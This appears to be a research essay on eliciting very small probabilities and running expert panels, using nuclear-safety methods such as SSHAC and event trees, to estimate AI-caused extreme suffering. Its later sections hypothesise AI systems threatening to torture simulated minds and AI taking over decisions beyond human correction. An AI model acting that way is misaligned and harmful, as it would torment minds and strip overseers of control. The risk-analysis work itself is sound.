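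The examples may also have made a respondent realise that 2% is 6,000 times the risk of death by lightning, and decide that this wasn't what they had meant. In that case the second answer is better. Or the respondent, seeing the question again with a list of tiny probabilities, may have guessed that the researchers thought the first answer was too high.

The survey can't separate the effect of the scale from the effect of the examples, because the institute changed both at once. Four groups of new respondents would separate them, with two groups answering in percentages and two in "1 in X", and one group in each pair seeing examples. Anchoring and the search for a number that means "very unlikely" would still be hard to tell apart, since either would make answers follow the list. A respondent anchored by the list and one who means "less likely than anything here" will both choose the bottom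 entry.

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments similar to the four-group design, but on more ordinary hazards. People estimated small risks on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without a set of comparison risks. The choice of scale strongly affected the size of the estimates. Comparison risks did not reduce that effect, but they did reduce gross overestimates of rare events. Both changes in the extinction survey therefore probably mattered.

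As of September 2024, the institute had not given this test to superforecasters or experts. Their answers would probably change less than the public's did, because experts have usually thought about the subject before and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But even if the effect were a thousand times weaker among AI experts, it would still divide their answers by 600, turning 3% into 1 in 20,000.

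Karger also described early results from a large experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, that used questions with checkable answers. Some ways of asking produced more accurate low probabilities than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up or which methods worked best. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), co-written by Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, says it is unclear how much superforecasting methods can improve judgements of rare, high-impact events.

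### Neglect, overweighting and zero

People usually ignore tiny probabilities, but when a question makes them think about an unlikely event, they give it too much weight. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, calls this a "Heisenberg effect", because measuring the belief changes it. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, and they exaggerated some causes regardless of their true frequency.

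Heard and Rakow (2022), in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*, report that people discount information about probability when a scenario is emotionally charged. A panel on extreme suffering would have to spend days discussing trillions of minds in agony, and it is hard to think of a more charged scenario.

Some ways of presenting a question push estimates down, so an analyst cannot correct for these effects by simply lowering every estimate. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, study how people who learn the small probability of every pathway to an outcome then judge the outcome itself less likely. One explanation they tested is that people misread the numbers.

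Careless answers about a very rare event are nearly always too high, because nobody can answer below zero. If one respondent in a hundred misreads the question and answers 50%, the average will be at least 0.5%, even if everyone else says one in a billion. *Public opinion about existential risk* summarises several surveys that Spencer Greenberg ran in 2017, which asked about human extinction within 50 years. Their medians ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, but their means ranged from 11% to 18%, because a minority gave very high answers.

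Some people round very small probabilities down to zero. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 7 of 163 participants put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Six of the seven were superforecasters. The lowest answer above zero was about 1 in 100 billion. Excluding the zeros, the middle 90% of answers ranged from roughly 1 in a million to 37%. The spread among individuals using the same question format was therefore almost as large as the change in the public's median between formats.

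Grilo supposes that the people who answered zero meant "astronomically low", which is probably right. Taken literally, zero means that no evidence could change their minds, even evidence that the event had begun. Replacing zero with one in a trillion barely changes a median, but it does affect some other ways of combining answers. An interviewer should therefore ask anyone who says zero whether they mean that the event is impossible or only that its probability is negligible. When the question is about extreme suffering, some experts might mean impossible. A philosopher who is certain that software can't feel anything could give zero for suffering in digital minds, and the interviewer should then record that claim about consciousness along with the forecast.

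### Better ways to ask

On an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%, every probability below 1% falls in the lowest hundredth of the line. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to each factor of ten, so the step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 is as long as the step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested dropping the line and having respondents first choose an order of magnitude, then narrow it down.

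Fine distinctions between probabilities can be useful. Barbara Mellers and Jeffrey Friedman, who studied geopolitical forecasts, told the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories make forecasts less accurate, and that the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. But nobody could compare forecasts with outcomes to check whether forecasters can tell one in a million from one in ten million, because that would take millions of resolved questions.

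A logarithmic scale also needs endpoints, and respondents may take its range as a hint about the answer. The midpoint of a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion is 1 in 100,000. If the scale stops at 1 in 100,000, the midpoint is 1 in 1,000. An unsure expert who picks the middle will therefore give a probability a hundred times higher on the shorter scale.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend logarithms for scoring as well. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. The logarithmic score is ln(f). Zero is again perfect, but there is no worst score.

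| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Logarithmic score if it happens | Logarithmic score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.996 | −6.9 | −0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 1.999996 | −13.8 | −0.000001 |
| Zero | 2 | −∞ | 0 |

If an event happens, the Brier score penalizes a forecaster who called it impossible scarcely more than one who gave it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. Logarithmic scoring might stop experts from answering zero on practice questions, but it won't make them careful about extreme suffering itself, because nobody expects to be around to be scored on it.

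The same paper proposes reversing the question, so that the researcher fixes the probability and the forecaster supplies the quantity. A panel could ask, "What total number of years in inescapable distress do you think the future has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding?" Repeating the question for other probabilities would trace a hazard curve without asking anyone to come up with a tiny probability. But an expert who thinks the chance of any such distress is 1 in 10,000 will answer "none", and the panel will learn only that the expert's probability is below 1 in 1,000.

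Comparison with known risks is easy to try. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and revised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The actual figure is about 1 in 50,000. The comparison raised her estimate, whereas the examples and the new scale in the extinction survey together lowered people's estimates.

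That is one person and one question, and Karger said he didn't know whether the method helps on average. In experiments on risk ladders, comparison risks reduced the most extreme overestimates, but there was no evidence that they made people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. Lower numbers are an improvement only if the original ones were too high. Many people do overestimate the risk from bee stings, but we don't know whether they overestimate the risks from AI.

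Since no format is known to be right, a panel could use two and publish both sets of answers. Each expert would give a percentage in one session and a "1 in X" answer some weeks later, with half the panel doing it in the opposite order. The delay is needed because an expert who remembers writing 1% will convert it to 1 in 100. If an expert answers 1% and 1 in 100,000, the interviewer should show them both answers and ask which one they would defend and why. Averaging the two would produce a number that the expert never believed. If the expert can't choose, the panel should report that the estimate is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

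### Lightning has a base rate

Practice on rare events with known frequencies is the most promising of these remedies because it is the only one that researchers can check against correct answers. Experts could estimate deaths from lightning, bicycles and falling fridges, see the answers and try again. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also suggest practice on simulated worlds where the organisers know the real probabilities, such as climate models in which trends either continue or suddenly accelerate.

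Practice of this kind could teach experts what small probabilities mean. An expert who has badly misjudged how likely ten rare causes of death are may stop using 1% to mean "hardly ever". If experts' answers in percentages and in "1 in X" form were closer after training, that would be good evidence that the training had fixed part of the problem.

It would not be evidence that their beliefs about AI were right. A person who misjudges lightning deaths is wrong about something officials count every year, and last year's count is an excellent guide to this year's. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that AI extinction has no reference class (a set of similar past cases from which to work out a frequency), though it treats this as a difference of degree. Karger accepts that moving from events with base rates to events without them is hard. He suggests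 doing it gradually, for instance by asking how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now, when the old rate still helps but technology may have changed it. Skill may still not carry over. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock point out that a century of research has found it hard to make training in one subject improve performance in another, even when the two differ only on the surface.

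An expert can estimate the very small probability of being killed by lightning by counting deaths, but she can reach a very small probability of extreme suffering only by argument, and the argument may be wrong. Suppose she gives 1 in 30 million because she is convinced that software can't suffer and that no ruler will ever be able to torture people on that scale. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is mistaken, and a 1 in 100 chance of extreme suffering if she is, the probability is at least 1 in 100,000, or 300 times her answer. Estimating deaths from lightning gives her no practice at judging how often arguments like hers fail.

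## Running an expert panel

If an expert is sure that software can't suffer, a colleague who disagrees is more likely than she is to find the flaw in her argument, provided that both have read the same evidence and have to answer each other's questions. American seismologists learned how much these conditions matter after two large studies of the same question produced different results.

### Why the committee blamed procedure

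In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, each estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Large earthquakes are rare there, so both studies relied heavily on experts. The two average results differed considerably, and the experts within each study disagreed too. (A single expert drove much of the Livermore average.)

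The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which worked for four years. Its members, Budnitz and colleagues, blamed procedure more than science, so the SSHAC process consists largely of rules about who does what, and when.

The way a panel is run could affect its estimates. Suppose one study asks ten seismologists for estimates by post and averages them, while another has the same ten question each other before giving their estimates. If one of them has overlooked a dataset, the mistake will affect the first study's average, but in the second study a colleague will probably spot it.

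The process has since spread to Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, according to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018). After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC asked American nuclear plants to re-evaluate their seismic hazard. By 2018, all of them had a Level 3 study, the second highest of the four levels.

### Four levels of effort

All four levels have the same aim and require independent reviewers who follow the work as it happens. Higher levels involve more people, who interact more.

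| Level | People | Contact with outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two integrators and two reviewers | Little or none |
| 2 | A small team and at least two reviewers | Individual calls, emails or meetings |
| 3 | Teams of five or more, and four to seven reviewers | At least three workshops |
| 4 | Five to ten experts (or four to six small teams) for each half of the model, and four to seven reviewers | At least three workshops |

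The model has two halves because a seismic study must estimate both how often earthquakes occur nearby and how strongly they would shake the site. At Level 2 and above, the team also runs a preliminary calculation to see which uncertainties affect the result most. Costs rise most between Level 2 and Level 3, where the workshops begin.

At Level 3, each team works out a single logic tree through debate. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a separate tree with help from a facilitator, who then combines the trees, often with equal weights. The NRC has equal confidence in both levels, and sponsors have mostly chosen Level 3 because it is less trouble.

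### Advocates and judges

The SSHAC process separates the people who argue for a theory from the people who decide how much weight it gets. A resource expert presents a dataset, such as the record of past earthquakes in a region, and explains its gaps without drawing conclusions about the hazard. A proponent expert argues for a particular model and defends it against questions. Evaluators question both experts and judge how good each model is. The same evaluators then act as integrators, who build the logic tree and set its weights. They must give written reasons for their choices, including for leaving any model out.

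One person may play several roles but must announce each change. An evaluator who has published a model can argue for it as a proponent for an hour, but must then go back to being impartial. This is hard, but the NRC reports that people in this position have pointed out weaknesses in their own models and sometimes advised against using them. However, the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), which covers subjects other than earthquakes, warns that people find it hard to switch completely. If an evaluator keeps favouring one side, the team's leader must deal with it and, if nothing changes, remove that person.

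A researcher who has spent years arguing that conflict between AIs could lead to extreme suffering would make a good proponent, and so would a philosopher who thinks no computer can feel anything. Neither would decide how much weight the other's view gets.

### From shared data to a final report

A Level 3 team first collects the relevant data, models and methods in a database that every evaluator can use. At the first workshop, resource experts present the data and the team identifies the issues that most affect the result. At the second, proponents of rival models debate them in front of the evaluators. The team then builds a preliminary logic tree in smaller working meetings, and an analyst calculates the hazard from it. At the third workshop, the team sees how much each branch contributes, and the reviewers challenge the team's choices. The team revises the tree and explains the final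 version to the reviewers. The analyst then recalculates the hazard, and the team writes a report detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the calculation.

The SSHAC process depends on feedback because experts are expected to learn during the project, whereas classical expert elicitation treats them as already knowing the answer, which an interviewer only has to extract. But an evaluator who sees an early estimate of the hazard may anchor on it, either by defending it or by adjusting the model until the answer looks familiar. The NRC therefore suggests presenting early results on a relative scale, for example by dividing every level of shaking by its value in a reference case. Evaluators can then see which choices matter without learning whether the site looks dangerous. The NRC also advises teams not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because people who have put a lot of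 work into defending a position are reluctant to give it up.

A panel on extreme suffering could copy the relative scale directly. An analyst might tell the evaluators that the estimate falls by a factor of five if AIs can make binding agreements with each other. The evaluators would not need to know whether it falls from 5% to 1% or from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000.

The NRC's advice on training experts to avoid bias is inconsistent. In 2018, it wrote that the most effective remedy is to tell experts that biases exist and encourage them to resist. In 2024, it wrote that very few training methods have been shown to work and that nobody can eliminate such biases. It is safer to plan on the later view and hide the total from experts, which works even if they have forgotten the training.

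### Neither a vote nor a compromise

In 1997, the committee wanted each study to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of what the larger informed technical community would conclude. "Informed" meant having seen all the project's data and taken part in its discussions, so the evaluators had to imagine what other seismologists would think if they had done the same. Many people instead treated the task as a poll of existing opinion, according to the NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). The NRC changed the goal to the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations" to prevent this misunderstanding. The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range extends to the highest and lowest values that someone could defend.

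Suppose eight of ten experts favour a theory of consciousness on which computers can't suffer, and two favour a theory on which they can. Integrators would keep both theories as branches of the logic tree, and might give the minority's theory a weight of 40% if its arguments seemed nearly as strong. A vote would adopt the majority's theory, and a forced consensus might produce a statement vague enough for all ten to sign. A Level 3 team must still agree on a single tree, but its members can agree on the weights without agreeing on which theory is true.

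The integrators could also give the minority's theory no weight. The NRC tells teams to leave out any model they consider indefensible, rather than give it a token weight to look open-minded. For rare events, a token weight can account for most of the result. Suppose a team gives 1% of the weight to a model it doesn't believe, which puts the chance of extreme suffering at one in ten, and the rest to models that put it at one in a million. The combined estimate is then about one in a thousand, and almost all of it comes from the model with 1% of the weight.

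If the team removes that model, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000. Deciding which arguments are defensible could therefore matter more to a panel on extreme suffering than all its other work on the weights. Without measurements that could rule a model out, the panel would usually have to judge models by argument alone, and philosophers have long defended most positions on consciousness.

The NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove a study has captured the full range, so confidence has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the reviewers' endorsement.

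### Later rules, and rules for other subjects

The 1997 report dealt mostly with Level 4. In 2012, the NRC added practical detail on Level 3, drawn from fifteen years of projects, and said that the process had moved far enough from classical elicitation to need a different name, "multiple-expert assessment". The 2018 guidelines added guidance on Levels 1 and 2 and required reviewers to be involved throughout even the smallest study. Under these guidelines, a small team can check whether an old study needs replacing by carrying out a Level 1 study with the latest evidence and comparing the results. Seismologists hope a good Level 3 study will last for years, but a panel on AI might need this kind of check every few months.

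The 2024 guidance adapts the process to other technical questions. The NRC first tried it out on damage to electrical cables in fires, mistakes by reactor operators and leaking valves. The guidance uses some terms from seismic studies differently. Proponents in a seismic study advocate models and have no part in setting the weights, whereas here they provide the probabilities, and a separate group of integrators combines them. The goal is again to represent the views of the technical community. For extreme suffering, the 2018 goal of covering the defensible interpretations fits better, because there is hardly a technical community to represent.

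In the NRC's experience, the biggest challenge is probably getting all the experts to understand the question in the same way. In the project on operators' mistakes, the organisers asked how likely a certain condition was to lead to a certain error, but several experts instead estimated how often the condition occurs. The organisers corrected them repeatedly over two workshops, but one expert still answered the wrong question, and the lead integrator left that expert's answers out. Experts on AI could just as easily confuse the chance that AIs come into conflict with the chance that a conflict between them causes extreme suffering.

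### Delphi surveys and the IDEA protocol

In a Delphi survey, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons in between. They don't have to contradict a prominent colleague in person, and hundreds can take part. The NRC, by contrast, found that its workshops became less effective and harder to manage with more than six or seven experts giving judgments.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. It covered 24 types of risk, but experts rated the severity only of those they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic,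 over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe if nothing changes was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%, which fell to 12% with pragmatic efforts. Even with those efforts, no risk averaged below 5%.

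An outcome counts as "catastrophic" here if it kills more than a million people or causes more than $100 billion in damage, roughly the cost of a very severe hurricane. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have given much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, for catastrophes with a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths. A loss of $50 billion fits no category on the scale, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

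For extreme suffering, the main problem is that the top of the scale, "catastrophic", includes both a disaster that kills two million people and a future with a trillion minds in agony, so the answers can't separate them. One of the 24 risks did concern the welfare of AI systems, but none of the scale's ten areas of harm covered harm to an AI. Experts were instructed to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it, which many found difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the answers about this risk out of their main charts and warned against reading the low ratings as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

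The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) falls between a Delphi survey and a SSHAC study. Each expert privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess. A facilitator shows everyone the anonymised answers, the group discusses the reasons behind them, and each expert privately answers again. The facilitator then averages the final answers. A group can do all this online within a few weeks. Researchers have used the protocol in models of AI risk.

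In both methods, every participant's estimate goes into the result. The result therefore depends heavily on who takes part, and nobody is responsible for noticing when a popular argument is weak.

### Cost, integrators and blind spots

A Level 3 study is expensive. It needs 18 people, not counting outside experts: two teams of five, four reviewers, a project manager working at least half-time, a coordinating integrator, a database manager and an analyst. An electricity company can justify the cost for a reactor, but a study of this size might occupy a large share of the people who work on s-risks. The 2018 guidelines allow a cheaper option, a Level 2 study with one or two workshops added. In the valve project, the NRC replaced the first workshop with individual video interviews and held only one group meeting.

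Critics can also object that the result depends on a handful of integrators. To guard against this, integrators work in teams, explain their weights in writing and answer reviewers' questions throughout. However, reviewers judge whether the team has justified its weights, not whether they would have chosen the same ones, so two honest teams could give the same theory weights of 10% and 40% and both pass review. That difference is tolerable, but a difference over whether to include a model at all may not be. A project could test how much the result depends on the team by having two small teams attend the same workshops and then build their trees separately. If their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, readers should not put much trust in either.

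Experts who have read the same papers may also share the same mistakes, and days of discussion can make this worse. The NRC warns that teams tend to make their ranges too narrow, partly because they rely on published models. It tells them to invite researchers whose models are controversial, to draw members from different organisations and to build new models where the existing ones fall short. These measures help if someone outside the team already holds the missing view, but not if nobody has thought of it yet.

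### Who could judge what

The NRC advises against expert elicitation when there are too few experts to represent the technical community. A panel made up only of s-risk researchers would not meet this standard, since there are few of them and many share an outlook. But thousands of people study separate parts of the problem.

| Group | What its members could judge | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | What training produces, and how a near miss might happen | Evaluators |
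| Philosophers of mind and consciousness scientists | Which systems could suffer, and on which theories | Evaluators, or proponents of rival theories |
| Animal-welfare scientists | How to recognise distress in a creature that can't describe it | Resource experts |
| Historians and political scientists | Why regimes torture or enslave, and why bargaining fails | Evaluators |
| Economists of computing | How many AI systems people could afford to run, and for what | Resource experts |
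| S-risk researchers and their critics | The arguments for and against each route | Proponents |
| Professional forecasters | Whether the probabilities are consistent with one another | Evaluators |

A panel on extreme suffering should assign each question to the people competent to answer it. A machine-learning researcher's opinion about consciousness is about as reliable as any other well-read amateur's, and experts don't always recognise such limits. In the valve project, the organisers let people skip questions outside their field, but most answered nearly everything. The organisers then had them rate their own expertise in each area from 1 to 5, but neither the organisers nor the reviewers thought this solved the problem. The question proposed earlier, about years of inescapable distress, makes it easier to assign questions by expertise, because computer scientists and historians can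 answer it while the specialists on consciousness give their probabilities separately.

Staff at AI companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, but their employers have a stake in the answer. The NRC would not normally take judgments from employees of the companies it regulates unless their knowledge is unique. AI company staff could serve as resource experts, who explain how a model was trained but don't estimate the risk. Researchers at organisations devoted to s-risks have a conflict of interest too, since donors would have less reason to support their work if the probability turned out to be negligible.

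### Limiting self-selection

People who agree to spend months thinking about extreme suffering will probably be more worried about it than those who decline. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people through a database and personal referrals, and 163 of them took part. The other 109 or so participants, about 40% of the panel, must have come through a public self-nomination form or professional networks.

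Suppose, for illustration, that people who have attended an effective altruism meetup put the chance of extreme suffering at 2% on average, and everyone else at 0.1%. If about 42% of a survey's respondents have attended one, as in the expert group of the 2022 extinction tournament, the survey's average is about 0.9%. If only 5% have, the average is about 0.2%. The group's composition alone changes the result more than fourfold.

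Some people attend a meetup because they have already studied the arguments and found them convincing, so attending doesn't make them wrong. The division of roles in the SSHAC process allows a panel to use what these people know without counting their opinions. Self-selection among proponents does little harm as long as critics also argue the other side. Some critics will refuse to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did with the 2023 survey of AI researchers. If an invited proponent can't attend a SSHAC workshop, the NRC requires the team's leader to ensure that the evaluators still hear that person's views, and a panel could do the same for critics who decline.

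Organisers need to choose evaluators much more carefully. They could list everyone who has recently published in the leading journals of each relevant field, draw names at random and pay enough that interest in the subject isn't the main reason to accept. They could also limit evaluators with ties to effective altruism to perhaps one in five, and publish a second estimate that excludes them. The limit and the second estimate would correct only for ties that organisers know about, and a philosopher with no ties to the movement may still have accepted because the topic already frightened her.

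Organisers could put one question to everyone who declines to join the panel: is the chance of an AI outcome worse than extinction above or below 1 in 1,000? If most of those who decline say below and most of those who accept say above, readers will know that the panel leans towards higher estimates.

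## Breaking the outcome into steps

Even a well-chosen panel may struggle with a single question about extreme suffering, because so many things would have to happen first. Nuclear engineers had the same trouble with reactor meltdowns in the early 1970s, so they divided each accident into smaller events, estimated a probability for each and combined the results. Researchers now do something similar for AI risks. Dividing an outcome into steps makes a forecaster's reasoning easier to check, but the choice of steps can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

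### Event trees and fault trees

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, to lead a study of how likely a serious reactor accident was. Nobody had done this before. According to the American Nuclear Society, Stephen Hanauer, a safety official at the commission, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

About 60 people worked for three years on what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). By then, commercial reactors of the usual American type had run for a combined total of about 200 years without a meltdown. That record was too short to establish much about how often meltdowns would happen, because even at a rate of one in every 1,000 years of operation, there would have been an 82% chance of seeing none in 200.

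Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. One, the event tree, starts with something going wrong and works forwards. The example in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, starts with a burst pipe that drains the reactor's cooling water. Five things should then happen: the reactor shuts down, an emergency system cools the core, other systems remove radioactivity from the containment building, others remove heat from it, and the building stays intact. Each either happens or doesn't, so the tree splits in two at each step and ends in 32 possible sequences.

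Many sequences in such a tree are impossible or pointless. For example, if emergency cooling fails in the first few minutes, the core melts whether or not the later phase of cooling would have worked. The team removed these sequences and cut one version of the tree from 32 sequences to 12.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose a cooling system fails if both of its pumps fail or if its valve sticks. If each pump fails one time in 100, independently of the other, and the valve sticks one time in 1,000, the system fails about 11 times in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011). The engineers had records of how often pumps and valves fail and how often operators make mistakes, so they could estimate how often a whole system would fail, even one that had never failed, and use that figure for a branch of the event tree.

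The team estimated that an average reactor would melt down about once in 20,000 years of operation. With 100 reactors, that meant about a one in 200 chance each year of at least one meltdown among them.

### Adding expert judgement and uncertainty

The study's executive summary made nuclear power look extremely safe. It suggested that an accident at any of 100 plants that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteor strike that killed as many. Notes under the graphs gave the uncertainty in the nuclear probabilities as a factor of five either way. The data were too limited to justify such confidence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later wrote in *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history. In 1977 the agency set up an outside review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but judged the study's error ranges far too narrow.

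The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to improve on the 1975 study in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five plants that engineers usually call NUREG-1150. Panels of experts gave judgements on the issues that seemed likely to contribute most to the risk. *Use of Expert Judgment in NUREG-1150* explains that this allowed a comprehensive analysis of uncertainty, which the 1975 study had lacked. For important questions, experts gave a range of values with a probability for each part of the range. A computer then drew one value for each uncertain quantity, calculated the risk, and repeated the process many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of answers instead of a single figure.

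The experts drew their own event trees. For the Surry plant in Virginia, three experts used the same tree to estimate how badly a single coolant pump might leak. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission appendix includes a longer tree that one of them used for all three pumps together. The longer tree is useful because whatever damages one pump may well damage the others, so the chance that all three leak is not the chance for one pump cubed.

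### A five-step chain

The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. For five steps A₁ to A₅,

P(all five) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × P(A₄ | A₁ to A₃) × P(A₅ | A₁ to A₄),

where the vertical line means "given that". Every step after the first is conditional, so an expert must estimate it in the world where all the earlier steps have already happened.

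Here is an invented chain for one route to extreme suffering, conflict between AI systems:

1. Before 2100, at least two AI systems with incompatible goals each control enough computers to run trillions of minds.
2. One of them threatens to put minds into inescapable distress unless the other gives way.
3. Bargaining between them fails.
4. The system that made the threat carries it out.
5. The distress adds up to at least 100 trillion years by the end of 2100.

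If each of the five steps has a probability of 0.1, the chain has a probability of one in 100,000. If each has a probability of 0.3, the chain's probability is about one in 410, which is about 240 times higher. These numbers are only illustrative, but few people could say with confidence whether bargaining between two such systems would fail 10% or 30% of the time.

The errors would partly cancel if an expert's guesses were too high at some steps and too low at others. If the errors were independent and typically a factor of three at each of the five steps, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 12 (3 to the power √5). But someone who is gloomy about AI at step 2 will probably also be gloomy at step 4, and errors in the same direction multiply without cancelling.

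A published tree for human extinction or permanent disempowerment shows another weakness. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, nobody can correct them when they later go wrong (p₄). Two paths lead to disaster, so

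p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose values that roughly reproduce the overall estimates of well-known people. They warn against attributing the values to those people. Setting all four to 50% gives an overall probability of 19%. Setting p₁ to 20% and the rest to 10% gives 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the 2022 extinction tournament. Anyone can work backwards like this from a total they already believe, and the finished tree will appear to support it. A panel could guard against this by recording its answers for each step before anyone combines them.

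### Steps that share a cause

One failure in a reactor can disable several safety systems at once, which Rasmussen's team called a common-mode failure. The emergency systems in their example all needed electricity, so the team gave the power supply its own branch. In one type of reactor, three of the systems that inject water also drew on the same tank. In the toy fault tree above, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000. If a power cut also stops both one time in 1,000, they fail together 11 times as often.

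The product rule is correct even when steps are connected, as long as each probability is conditional on the steps before it. It is a mistake to estimate each step separately and multiply the results. In the conflict chain, spite is an obvious common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has made the AI systems spiteful. If it has, steps 2, 3 and 4 each have a probability of 70%, and if it hasn't, each has a probability of 3.3%. An expert who considers each step by itself will answer about 10% for each (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 3.3%).

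But a threat is evidence of spite. Once one system has threatened the other, the chance that the systems are spiteful rises from 10% to 70%, so the chance that bargaining fails is about 50%. If bargaining then fails, spite is almost certain.

| Step | Estimated separately | Given the steps before it |
|---|---|---|
| 2. One system makes a threat | 10% | 10% |
| 3. Bargaining fails | 10% | 50% |
| 4. The system carries out the threat | 10% | 69% |
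| All three | 0.1% | 3.4% |

If steps 1 and 5 stay at 10%, the probability of the whole chain is about one in 3,000 instead of one in 100,000. An interviewer could reduce this mistake by asking, before each step, what the earlier steps would reveal about the systems involved.

Connections between steps can also lower the overall probability. A public threat to torture trillions of minds might frighten governments into shutting down both systems, which would make step 5 less likely than it seems when considered on its own.

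Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook connections between the probabilities of different events. They give the example of phishing, where attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so a model that treats the 101st attempt as independent of the earlier ones will underestimate the chance of an eventual success. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Allowing for the connections takes a lot of work because the number of pairs that might be connected grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

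### Missing branches

A tree includes only the accidents somebody thought of. The summary of the 1975 study conceded that there was "no way of proving" that the study covered every important sequence, though the team had screened thousands and thought it unlikely that they had missed one.

Analysts can also leave out a branch on purpose. Rasmussen's team considered the used fuel that plants keep in pools and judged that releases from it would be unlikely and small. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later complained that plants' risk assessments were too optimistic because they considered only damage to the reactor core.

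People are bad at noticing what a list of causes leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would cause the failure. Those who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without three of the branches, including the ignition and the starting system. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47%, but the group gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

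Experts who saw only the conflict chain might similarly forget about sadistic rulers, near misses in alignment and suffering AI workers. To include separate routes, an analyst calculates the chance that at least one of them happens. If the routes are independent, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which is close to the sum of the probabilities when they are all small.

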